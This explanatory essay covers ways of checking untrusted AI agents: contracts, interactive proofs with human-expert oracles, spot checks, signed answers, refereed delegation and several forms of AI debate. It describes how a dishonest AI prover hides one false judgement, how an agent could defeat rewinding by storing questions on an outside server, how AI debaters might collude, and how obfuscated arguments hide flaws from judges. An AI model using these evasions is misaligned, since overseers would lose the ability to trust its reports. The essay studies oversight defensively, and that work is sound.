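The new algorithms don't automatically speed up the search for contracts either. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen observe that the problems they study are in NP, so one could solve a contract problem by translating it into 3SAT. But the translation usually makes the problem larger. If a job with m signals became a formula with m² variables, an algorithm that takes exp(N/√log N) steps on N variables would be slower than trying all 2ᵐ outcomes. OpenAI's algorithm gives no speedup in practice, because it differs from exhaustive search only on formulas too large to store.

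### Settling for a simple contract

The worst-case results are less discouraging for a principal who would be content with a reasonable profit, because the contracts that are hard to find are often ones that nobody would sign. In the MAX-3SAT construction with 30 variables, for example, a contract that rewards a single satisfying pattern pays about 105 billion, with a probability of one in a billion, for a job worth 100. If the principal had a realistic limit on payments, that pattern would be useless to her and she would have no reason to search for it, though some other contract problems would still be hard.

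She can also calculate the most she could be losing by using a simple contract. The agent never accepts less than zero, so no contract can earn her more than the largest possible surplus, which is easy to calculate when the actions are listed. In the first example, the largest surplus is 4 and a linear contract earns 3, so she knows without solving a linear program that the best contract can raise her profit by at most a third. The best contract actually raises it by a sixth. If her linear contract earned only a tenth of the surplus, she would have a reason to look further, although even the best contract might do no better.

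If the principal looks further, she can let someone else search. The best contract needs only a few nonzero payments, so she can quickly calculate what each action would earn the agent under any proposed contract, and therefore what the contract would earn her. The proposal could even come from an AI system she doesn't trust. But there is no known quick way to convince her that no better contract exists.

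Linear contracts have another advantage when the agent is more capable than the principal, who is unlikely to have thought of everything the agent could do. Dütting and colleagues' survey describes a result by Carroll (2015) that when a principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions, a linear contract gives her the best guarantee of any contract against the actions she doesn't know about.

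The first example shows why. With a share of 1/2, the agent can earn 1 after costs from the listed actions. It will choose an unlisted action only if that action pays it at least 1 on average, in which case the principal, who keeps the other half, also gets at least 1. The best contract for the listed actions pays 3 for the top outcome and gives the agent 0.5 after costs. If the agent finds a costless way to produce the top outcome slightly more than one time in six, and nothing otherwise, it will prefer this to the listed actions. The principal's profit will then fall from 3.5 to about 0.67, which is less than the minimum of 1 that the half share guarantees.

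But the principal can pay the agent a share of the reward only if she can observe it. A company can pay a salesperson a commission because it can count the sales, but a list of the laws a firm has broken produces no income for the principal to share.

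## When correctness depends on human judgement

In the company records example, nobody can write the legal expert's judgement as a program, so complexity theorists treat the expert as an oracle. The rest of the work can still be an ordinary program, which might query the expert about every page and combine the answers as the statute requires. The agent then claims that this program outputs "no" when given the expert's true answers.

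### Why the algebra fails

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier had to evaluate a formula's polynomial at a point such as x = 10, y = 3. Suppose an expert's judgement O(x, y) replaces the part "x or y" of that formula. A polynomial that matches the expert on 0s and 1s does exist:

O(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + O(0,1)(1 − x)y + O(1,0)x(1 − y) + O(1,1)xy.

The verifier can ask the expert all four possible questions and compute the value. If the answers match "or", she gets −17, as before. But a page of 2,000 characters is about 16,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, and the polynomial has a term for each. The prover could tell her the value, but she couldn't check it.

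The theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, meaning that it fails for some oracles. Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that, with a random oracle, some problems solvable in polynomial memory have no interactive proof.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute concluded from this, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to matter for AI safety. Chen and colleagues adopt the rule. Irving had no exact definition of a non-relativizing result, and he thought somebody might find a useful exception. The rule applies only to messy settings in which people, or something like them, do the checking, so it doesn't count against sum-check when the task is fully specified. Relativizing is also only a necessary condition, because an oracle that both parties can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machine's intuition.

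### One lie in a million

No single-prover method can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle answers each new question at random and gives the same answer whenever that question is repeated. For any running time t, they describe a computation of about t steps that the verifier can't check without asking the oracle a number of questions proportional to t.

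The theorem holds even if she can question the prover over many rounds, receive messages as long as the computation, and use more computing time than running the program herself would take. It holds even then if she needs protection only from provers with limited computing power.

Suppose the output depends on each of a million judgements, as it does when the agent claims that no page in a million-page file shows a violation. A dishonest prover can change one answer and do everything else honestly. Its messages are then the same as an honest prover would send if the expert had given the changed answer, so the verifier can detect the lie only by asking the expert that question. If she asks 1,000 questions at random, she has a 0.1% chance of catching it, and she would have to ask half a million for an even chance. Cryptography can't help, because the dishonest prover needs no more computing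 power than an honest one.

Paying the agent can help, since Azar and Micali's two-round contract can reward it for correctly computing a product of inputs, which is just as sensitive to a change in a single input. But the contract doesn't protect against an agent that wants a false answer accepted for other reasons.

The theorem also depends on the oracle having no structure and the output being fragile. If the principal can assume more about either, she may need to ask far fewer questions.

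### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. With a million judgements and ε = 1%, a prover must falsify more than 10,000 answers to change the output. Each random check then has more than a 1% chance of finding a false answer, and 500 checks miss them all with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With the same ε, 500 checks would also be enough for a computation with a billion judgements.

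Their most efficient protocol for such computations builds on Kilian's succinct argument. The prover runs the whole program, lists every question with the expert's answer, and sends the verifier a fingerprint of the list. It then proves that the fingerprint belongs to a list whose answers lead the program to produce exactly the listed questions and the claimed output. This statement doesn't involve the expert, so Kilian's method applies. To test whether the answers came from the expert, the verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the expert the same questions. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the verifier picked.

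This protocol is secure only if the prover can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It still saves nearly all of the expert's time, but it saves less of the verifier's computing time. Up to logarithmic factors, part of her computing time grows with εℓD, where ℓ is the number of judgements and D is the circuit's depth. For a million judgements, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, that product is a million.

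Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the program's first question is whether English law applies, and the answer determines all the other questions. The prover can lie about that one answer and report the rest truthfully. Under Chen and colleagues' definition this counts as one change, because each later answer is correct for the question posed after the lie. That single false answer may reverse the output, and checking 500 of a million answers at random would find it with probability 0.05%.

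### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues need only one oracle query, and no robustness, if the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree. For example, suppose the oracle answers any number x with x² + 1 modulo 101, and the program asks it about 3 and then 5. The prover commits to one polynomial for the questions, G(z) = 2z + 1, and another for the answers, F(z) = 4z² + 4z + 2. At z = 1 and z = 2, G gives the questions 3 and 5, and F gives the answers 10 and 26.

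To claim that the second answer was 27, the prover must commit to a different F, such as 4z² + 5z + 1. The verifier picks a random point, say z = 10, where G gives 21, and asks the oracle about 21. The oracle answers 442, which is 38 modulo 101, but the false polynomial gives 451, which is 47. As in sum-check, the true and false polynomials agree at no more than two points, so she misses the lie with probability at most 2/101.

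The program itself never queried 21. In general, the verifier can query a point that doesn't correspond to any real question, which a human expert can't answer. A database can be extended to such points, but the value at a typical point depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to read the whole database to answer one query. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

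The proof by Barbara and colleagues doesn't apply to these oracles. It compares two oracles that differ in very few answers, but two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

### Rewinding the prover

The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues, which erases the prover's memory of each question before the next is asked, also works for robust computations with an oracle. The prover first computes a long string that contains its claimed answers and the intermediate values of the computation. The string is encoded with an error-correcting code, so the verifier can recover individual entries reliably. She samples some of the claimed answers and checks them with the oracle.

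With ε = 1%, one run takes 180 oracle queries and accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. Ten runs reduce that probability to less than 1 in 59,000. Once the verifier has processed the program's description, her work for each input depends, up to logarithmic factors, only on the input and output lengths and 1/ε, and not on the circuit's size or depth. The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the computation.

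Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six nonzero pixels of an image as input and identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. The program queried it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether a majority of the answers were a given digit. The number of queries ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

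The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries at every size, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false output. At the largest size, that was about 840,000 times fewer queries than the program made. She needed so few because reversing the output typically meant changing about 30% of the answers. If changing 1% were enough, she would need about 2,800 queries for the same certainty.

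The verifier's computing time fell below the time needed to run the program directly once there were about seven million queries, and at the largest size it was 12% of the direct time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. These comparisons understate the potential benefit, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was only a table lookup. If an expert needed one second per answer, 67 million answers would take more than two years of continuous work, compared with 80 seconds for the verifier's checks.

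An AI agent with internet access could defeat the rewinding by saving each question on another server, reading it again after the rewind, and tailoring its next answer to it. The saved state must also include the source of the prover's random numbers.

The honest prover needs the oracle's answer to every question in the computation, not only to those the verifier checks. If the oracle is a human expert who has to supply all the answers, the protocol saves no expert time, so in practice the AI would have to predict what the expert would say.

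Suppose the AI's predictions are right for 99.5% of the questions. If the computation is 1%-robust, its output is still correct. But a verifier who makes 500 checks and rejects the claim at the first mismatch would reject this honest AI's claim 92% of the time. She could allow a few mismatches, but she would then need thousands of checks to reliably distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one just over 1%. An expert who answers the same question differently on different days would cause a similar problem, because the theorems assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

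### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They leave open which real tasks satisfy this assumption. The legal examples in both papers do not, at least in their simplest form, because a single passage or page can change the right answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against accidental errors, but not against a prover that concentrates its lies on one page. If five experts judge each of a million pages, the prover can hide a violation by falsifying three of the five million answers. That is a smaller fraction than the one in a million it would have to falsify if one expert judged each page, so random checks are even less likely to find the lie.

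A different kind of redundancy would make each violation affect many answers. The program could ask whether each of many random halves of the file contains a violation. Hiding one bad page would then require false answers to about half of the questions, and ten checks would miss all the false answers about once in a thousand times. But the expert would have to read half the file for each check, so two checks would take as much reading as the whole file.

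Outputs that depend on a large tally are often robust. If 60% of a million customer complaints concern late deliveries, a prover must change about a tenth of the judgements to reverse the majority. But the principal doesn't need a prover for this, because she can have someone judge a random sample of a few hundred complaints. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of their digit experiment. They say their protocol is needed when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which their test programs didn't do.

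A useful case must therefore be robust to errors in human judgement but too complicated to settle by sampling. One candidate is a statistical model fitted to a million human labels and applied to a new input. Checking 500 of the labels doesn't show what the model would output, and a few random errors in the labels may not change that output. But the output also has to stay the same under the worst possible choice of errors, because a dishonest prover would change the labels that matter most for that input.

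The principal also needs to know what fraction of the judgements the prover must change to reverse the output. Suppose she assumes it is at least 1% (ε = 1%), but 49.6% of a million judgements are "yes". The prover can create a false majority by changing just over 0.4% of them, and 500 checks will miss the lie about 13% of the time. For a simple vote, she can protect herself by accepting only majorities of at least 51%. For a longer program, finding the fraction may be harder than finding the output itself. The fraction is related to what complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity.

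### Signed answers

If the oracle signs its answers, the computation doesn't need to be robust. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an oracle that attaches a digital signature to each question and answer. Anyone with the oracle's public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can create one. A laboratory could sign its measurements this way, and a physician could sign medical judgements.

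The prover runs the program and collects the signed answers. It then gives the verifier a succinct argument that it has a complete record of the run, in which the program reaches the claimed output and every signature is valid. The verifier asks the oracle only for its public key. Beyond reading the input, her computing time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the program's running time. To falsify one of a million judgements, the prover would have to forge a signature or break the argument. Both are secure if nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash, so the method doesn't need elliptic curves.

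The drawback of signatures is that someone must make and sign every judgement. At one minute per page, an expert would need more than eight years of full-time work to judge a million pages. Signatures are therefore more useful when the oracle takes little effort to run, as with a database on trusted hardware, or when many people will rely on the same judgements.

The verifier also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the secret key safe. If the expert's opinion varies, a dishonest agent could submit the same page repeatedly until it got the answer it wanted. The signer that Chiesa and colleagues describe prevents this by returning the original signed answer whenever the agent repeats a question.

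### Keeping the data private

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in confidential data. Suppose an AI system has designed a drug, and a possible business partner wants evidence that the molecule passes laboratory tests. The owner doesn't want to reveal the structure, and the partner can't order a test without a sample that would reveal it. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the partner that the claim is true and disclose nothing else. Such proofs exist for fully specified computations, but Chiesa and colleagues show that some computations with an oracle have none, even if the verifier does more work than the computation itself requires.

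The proof uses a simplified version of the drug example. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible molecules and 100 tests, and each molecule passes each test with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes all 100. There is about a 37% chance that no such molecule exists, so the claim could easily be false.

A cheating prover picks a molecule at random, pretends that it passed every test, and follows the honest protocol using the invented results. The verifier sees the same messages as she would from an honest prover whose molecule really passed, so she can't tell the two cases apart unless she tests the molecule herself. Any protocol that reliably rejects the false claim must therefore lead her to test the molecule, and she can't do so without learning its structure. Such a protocol isn't zero-knowledge, and it fails even the weaker requirement that she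 can't work out a structure that passes.

The proof assumes that test results are random and unrelated, which real results are not, so private checks may still be possible for some drugs. Signed results also avoid the problem, because the verifier can rely on the laboratory's signatures instead of testing the molecule herself. The prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds valid signatures for all the results. The laboratory still sees the molecule and has to keep it secret.

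Debate, in which a second agent disputes the first one's claims, is another way around the theorem of Barbara and colleagues, because an opponent that has read the whole file can point the verifier to the one page that matters. Debate doesn't solve the privacy problem, though. If the opponent knows the secret, it can tell the verifier. If the opponent doesn't know it, the two can pool what they see, and Chiesa and colleagues' proof applies to the pair as if they were a single verifier.

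## Two competing agents before a weaker judge

If an agent hides the one page in a million that shows a violation, random checks will almost certainly miss it. But a second agent that has read the file and wants to prove the first one wrong can name the page, so the expert has to read only that page.

The theorem of Barbara and colleagues covers only a lone prover, so it doesn't rule this out. A lone prover who lies can leave out the expert's real answer, but an honest opponent's messages depend on it.

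### Refereed delegation

Computer scientists studied such contests long before AI developers did. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with two or more provers, at least one of them honest, to work by Feige and others in 1988 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied the idea to cloud computing in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). A client gives the same program to several servers and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest.

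Suppose the program takes a million steps and two servers report different outputs. Each server can use a hash function, as in Kilian's protocol, to compute a fingerprint of the machine's state (its memory contents and its place in the program) after any step. The servers agree on the starting state, because the judge supplied the program and the input, but they disagree on the final one. The judge asks both for the fingerprint after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, she repeats the comparison at the midpoint of the second half of the run, and if they differ, at the midpoint of the first half. Either way, the servers agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end, and after 20 halvings that stretch is a single step.

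Suppose the servers agree on the state after step 618,033 and disagree on the state after step 618,034. Each step reads and changes only a few memory cells. A server reveals those cells, along with the fingerprints needed to check them against the agreed state, and the judge runs the step herself. She rejects any server whose next fingerprint is wrong. The search uses about 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes, and the judge runs only one step out of a million. An honest server can't lose unless its opponent finds two inputs with the same fingerprint.

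This method needs no polynomials and works as well for a long chain of dependent steps as for a shallow circuit. The servers only have to run the program and hash its states. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a later version of the work, describes Quin, a prototype that handles ordinary Windows programs, and reports that it was practical on commercial cloud servers.

The judge can also use more than two servers. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes an extension in which she searches for a step on which the remaining servers disagree, eliminates those that got it wrong, and repeats. One honest server can therefore defeat 100 liars in at most 100 searches, whereas the liars would win a majority vote if they agreed on an answer.

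Blockchains use bisection to settle disputes about computations that are too long for every participant to repeat. In *Dave* (2024), the bisection ends at the first state on which two claims differ, and the blockchain then runs a single state transition to decide between them. A party that doesn't reply in time forfeits the match.

Bisection also works when the program consults an oracle. If the disputed step is a question to an expert, the judge asks the expert that one question.

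### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two agents debate before a human judge. The agents see a question, give their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each agent for winning.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where to go on holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, in which each agent attacks what it thinks is the other's weakest point, and never sees a full comparison of the destinations. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues consider an empirical question.

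For the theoretical version, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that reads the debate and decides who won. If agent A makes a single statement x and H checks it, A can win exactly when some x passes, which is the definition of NP. If agent B may reply with y, A needs an x that passes whatever B replies. With polynomially many turns, A can win exactly when

there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(x₁, y₁, x₂, …) accepts.

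Every problem in PSPACE has this form, so the agent with the true answer wins if it plays perfectly. In the place-name game, for example, two agents that disagree about who wins can settle the question by playing it, and the judge only has to check that each move follows the rules. Like interactive proofs, debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE.

The proof works with any oracle. H may consult an expert, but only about statements the agents have made, so nobody has to say what the expert's judgement would be at x = 10. The agents' turns correspond to "there is" and "for every" in the same way whatever H does.

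In counting problems, an opponent can replace the algebra of the sum-check protocol. The formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)" is true for 4 of the 8 possible settings. Suppose A claims 5 and splits them into 2 with x false and 3 with x true. B points to the 2, which should be 1. A splits it into 0 with y false and 2 with y true, and B points to the second number, which should also be 1. A splits that into 1 with z false and 1 with z true, and B points to the first. This leaves only the setting with x false, y true and z false. The judge evaluates the formula there and finds it false, so A loses.

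Without B to guide her, the judge could pick a half at random each time, but with 60 variables she would follow a lie of this kind to the end with probability only 1/2⁶⁰. Sum-check avoids the problem by spreading the error over almost every point of a large field. In a debate, B can point to the error only because it has done the count itself, which may mean trying 2⁶⁰ settings. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

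### Cross-examination

A hash function can stop a server from changing its record of a computation, but it doesn't settle what the words in a claim mean. Suppose A claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. A says that three are "up to 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". If B disputes the first count, A lists 2, 3 and 5. If B disputes the second, A lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct if its range includes 5, but adding them counts 5 twice.

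Cross-examination lets B question a separate copy of A that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. For example, B can ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. B then objects that the two ranges overlap if the copy says yes, or disputes the second count if it says no. If several copies give different answers, B shows the judge the contradiction. A therefore has to settle the details of its argument before it knows which part B will attack.

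Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit Barnes and Christiano with introducing cross-examination in 2020. They note that it is easy to apply to a language model, because one can run several copies of the model or delete earlier messages from its context. When the agents have unlimited computational power, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, because one agent can commit to an exponentially long argument and the judge reads only the part in dispute.

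### How much of the debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) introduced debate query complexity, a measure of the judge's effort. For a yes-or-no function, it is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript combined, for the honest agent to always be able to lead her to the right answer. The transcript can be any length.

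When two agents argue over the output of a function, the judge needs to read at most log₂(size) + 3 bits to decide between them, where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes the function and each gate has two inputs. Suppose agent A argues that the output is 0 and agent B that it is 1. A writes down the value of every gate, and B names one gate. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂(size) bits, and then reads A's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. She decides for B if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if B named the output gate and A's value for it is 1. Otherwise she decides for A.

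If the output really is 0, A can write down the true values and B will have no error to point to. If it is 1, A must either write 1 at the output or get some gate wrong, and B can name that gate. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

A different debate lets the judge read fewer bits when the circuit is shallow and made of "and" and "or" gates. If an "and" gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs is 0, and A points to one that is. If an "or" gate outputs 1, at least one of its inputs is 1, and B points to one that is. The agents work down from the output in this way until they reach a bit of the circuit's input, which the judge reads. For 1,023 gates in ten alternating layers, she reads 11 bits instead of 13.

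If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge in a debate must read at least log₂(n) bits. When she reads k bits and chooses each one based on those she has already read, there are fewer than 2ᵏ positions she could ever look at. If an input bit isn't among them, changing it could change the right answer but not her decision. Letting her choose positions at random and be wrong a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

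The main theorem is that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length piece of advice that is the same for all inputs of a given length. The proof that every function in this class has a debate in which the judge reads O(log n) bits starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. A then writes out every gate of the circuit the judge would have used to reach her decision, and B points to an error. The judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, where m is the circuit's size. Conversely, a judge who reads O(log n) bits has only polynomially many positions to choose from. The debate can therefore be cut to polynomial length, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as advice, can describe everything she does.

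Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs only around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, where n is the input length, the guarantee is that reading 43 bits is enough. That is still very few, but a human judgement can require reading far more than one bit. When the disputed step is a question to an expert, somebody has to read the whole question, which could be a page of legal records.

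It is also hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more bits than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would imply that any circuit solving it needs at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound the researchers could cite for an explicit problem was about 5n.

### Doubly efficient debate

These query bounds allow both agents unlimited computing power. In the 2023 paper, however, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest agent be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited power.

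If the expert always gives the same answer to the same question, both bisection and naming a wrong step meet this requirement. The honest agent runs a T-step program about once, which takes roughly T log T work. Bisection without fingerprints requires the judge to read whole intermediate states, which is impractical if the program uses a gigabyte of memory. With cross-examination, A writes out the whole run, B names one wrong step, and the judge reads only what that step depends on. She needs at most one answer from the expert, and the method requires neither cryptography nor the robustness that the single-prover protocols require.

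But human judgements vary, so the paper also considers an oracle that answers "yes" to each question with some fixed probability. Small lies then become hard to detect. Suppose a program reports a violation if the expert says "yes" to any of a million pages, and all the pages are clean. If A overstates the chance of a "yes" by one in a million on every page, no practical number of samples will expose the error on any one page, but together the errors raise the chance of a false report from zero to about 63%.

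The researchers therefore assume that the program is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the program outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ. K is about 1 for a program that asks one question and repeats the answer, and about a million for the program that looks for a single "yes" among a million answers.

The debate goes through the program step by step. At each question for the oracle, A states the probability of a "yes". A copy of each agent, questioned separately, supplies a number between 0 and 1. The agents add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the program receives a "yes" if the result is no larger than A's stated probability. As long as one agent picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result. B can stop the debate at any question by objecting to A's probability. The judge then asks people that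 question many times and decides for A if the proportion of "yes" answers is close enough to A's probability. If B never objects, the program's output stands.

In the paper's example, an AI system carries out a researcher's plan for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. One agent, A, excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the other agent, B, objects, people judge only that study, and A wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw.

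The number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the program, but it grows with K². In the published protocol, it is

192 × (150K)² × ln 100,

or about 20 million when K = 1. The proof is generous, and a standard normal approximation gives the same accuracy with about 2 million. One debate gets the right result with probability at least 3/5, so the judge needs the majority verdict of about 130 debates to reduce the error to 1%. The researchers also had a computer check a proof of the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*.

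These numbers rule out the simple search through a million pages, because K² would be about a trillion. The program could instead ask 101 experts about each page and take the majority answer. If each expert is wrong about 5% of the time on every page, K falls to about 4. But the formula then requires more than 300 million judgements, three times as many as the program would use. The protocol saves human effort only for much longer programs, or with much tighter constants.

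The honest agents also query the oracle many times at each step. During training, they do this by predicting what people would say, and only the judge asks real people. Once the system is in use, nobody asks people, and the user trusts A's output unless B objects.

The same protocols apply when A has to come up with the plan as well as carry it out. A writes down the plan and an argument for it, and the debate is about the program that checks the argument line by line. People must be able, in principle, to check the whole argument, even though they will judge only one step of it.

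### Honesty, ability and collusion

All these protocols fail if neither agent is honest. If A makes a false claim and B lets it pass, the judge accepts it. Debate gives B a reason to object because one agent's gain is the other's loss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in their protocols a feasible honest strategy always earns more on average than the opponent can, but this does not guarantee that training will find that strategy.

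The original version of debate needs equally able agents, because B has to find flaws in anything A can devise. In doubly efficient debate, the dishonest agent can be far more powerful than the honest one, but the honest one must be able to run the whole program and accurately predict the expert's answers, including the expert's mistakes. The theorems define the right output as the one the program gives with the expert's actual answers, so an agent that correctly judges a page that the expert would misjudge can lose the debate. If A's argument is not a computation that B can run, A may be able to hide a flaw where B can't feasibly find it.

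Finally, the agents must not collude. Two paid agents could avoid the work by agreeing on an invented answer. Kong and colleagues address this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent privately commits to its record of the computation, and the judge uses bisection to find the first block where the records differ. An agent that breaks the agreement and tells the truth receives a large reward. This works if the agents care only about their own payments. Two copies of the same AI model might share some other goal, and both might withhold the same flaws from the judge without communicating.

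A principal who can't rule out collusion could fall back on the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, but only for robust computations.

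## False arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

In doubly efficient debate, agent A has to write out its whole argument, and agent B has to be able to check all of it. An AI system may be unable to write out such an argument even if it reached its answer by a short computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version people can judge step by step may be far too long for the system to produce.

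The agents can avoid writing out the whole argument by debating recursively. A splits its claim into several subclaims, B disputes one of them, A splits that one, and so on until the judge can check what is left. With ten subclaims per round, six rounds lead to one of a million possible final claims, though A writes only 60 subclaims. But if A's claim is false, B has to dispute a false subclaim in every round to expose the error, and it may know that one of them is false without knowing which.

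### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of recursive debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who reasoned well but had failed at least one easy physics question. At first, dishonest debaters could evade questions or exploit ambiguous wording, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. But they found no rule that stopped dishonest debaters from building arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, someone could build such an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

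Debater A can use simple logic to hide the flaw in an argument for a false statement F. A picks a statement S that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely, then makes two subclaims, "S is true" and "if S is true, F is true", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one subclaim is false. It is the first if S is false and the second if S is true, so debater B can't tell which without settling S. A can then split each subclaim X further, using a new unsettled statement T each time, into "if T is true, X is true" and "if that first part is true, X is true". In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so both parts are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, exactly one of about a million final claims is false.

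To a judge, an honest argument can look much like a false one whose flaw is too hard to find. In one honest argument, the debaters had written out about 30 claims and were less than halfway through. The widest gap between their probabilities for a final claim was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a physics claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable.

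### A number that isn't prime

Suppose A claims that 91 is prime. B can refute this without knowing any of its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime.

A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, and the square root of 91 is about 9.5. So A defends its claim that 91 is prime with two subclaims, that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91 and that no number from 6 to 9 does. B knows from Fermat's theorem that one of these is false. It tries the eight candidates, finds that 7 divides 91, and disputes the second subclaim.

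Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose A argues that it is prime. B can tell that it isn't by applying Fermat's theorem, which takes about 2,000 squarings, but when Barnes and Christiano wrote, nobody had published a feasible way to find the factors. A can halve the range of possible factors about a thousand times before reaching a single number. If B guesses which half to dispute each time, its chance of ending at a factor is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Otherwise, the judge confirms that the last number doesn't divide RSA-2048 and A wins, even though both agents may know that A's argument is false.

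B could instead present its own argument, with a proof that the test is valid. But A can reply that one step in that proof is wrong and that it doesn't know which, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. B might convince the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so A's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. But they doubt that honest debaters can always argue this, and point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

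The judge will accept false arguments if she believes debater A whenever debater B can't name the flaw, but she will reject true ones if she believes B whenever it says there is a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that she can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if it were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it could be wrong only by having many flaws. This greatly reduces what debate can decide. With cross-examination and agents that have unlimited computation, debate can decide the problems in NEXP, but with agents limited to polynomial time, they expect it to decide only those in MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may use random checks.

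### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task so that B never has to name the flaw. A, the prover, answers the question, and B, the estimator, estimates how likely each possible answer is. A then splits its claim into subclaims, and B states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A, not B, chooses which subclaim the debate continues with and bets on whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim herself.

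A gains an amount proportional to B's error if it names the right direction, and loses that amount if it names the wrong one. The last bet compares B's probability with the judge's answer. Earlier bets compare B's probability for a claim with the probability implied by B's later estimates for its subclaims. If B gave a claim 80% and its estimates for the subclaims imply 30%, A gains 0.5 times the round's weight by betting that 80% was too high. A also receives a small reward at the start, proportional to the probability B gives to A's answer, and B loses whatever A gains from this reward and the bets.

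Suppose A defends a false claim with ten subclaims that all need to be true, and neither agent knows which one is false. B states that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If A picks a subclaim for the judge to check and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. A gets no initial payment either, because B gave A's answer no chance of being right.

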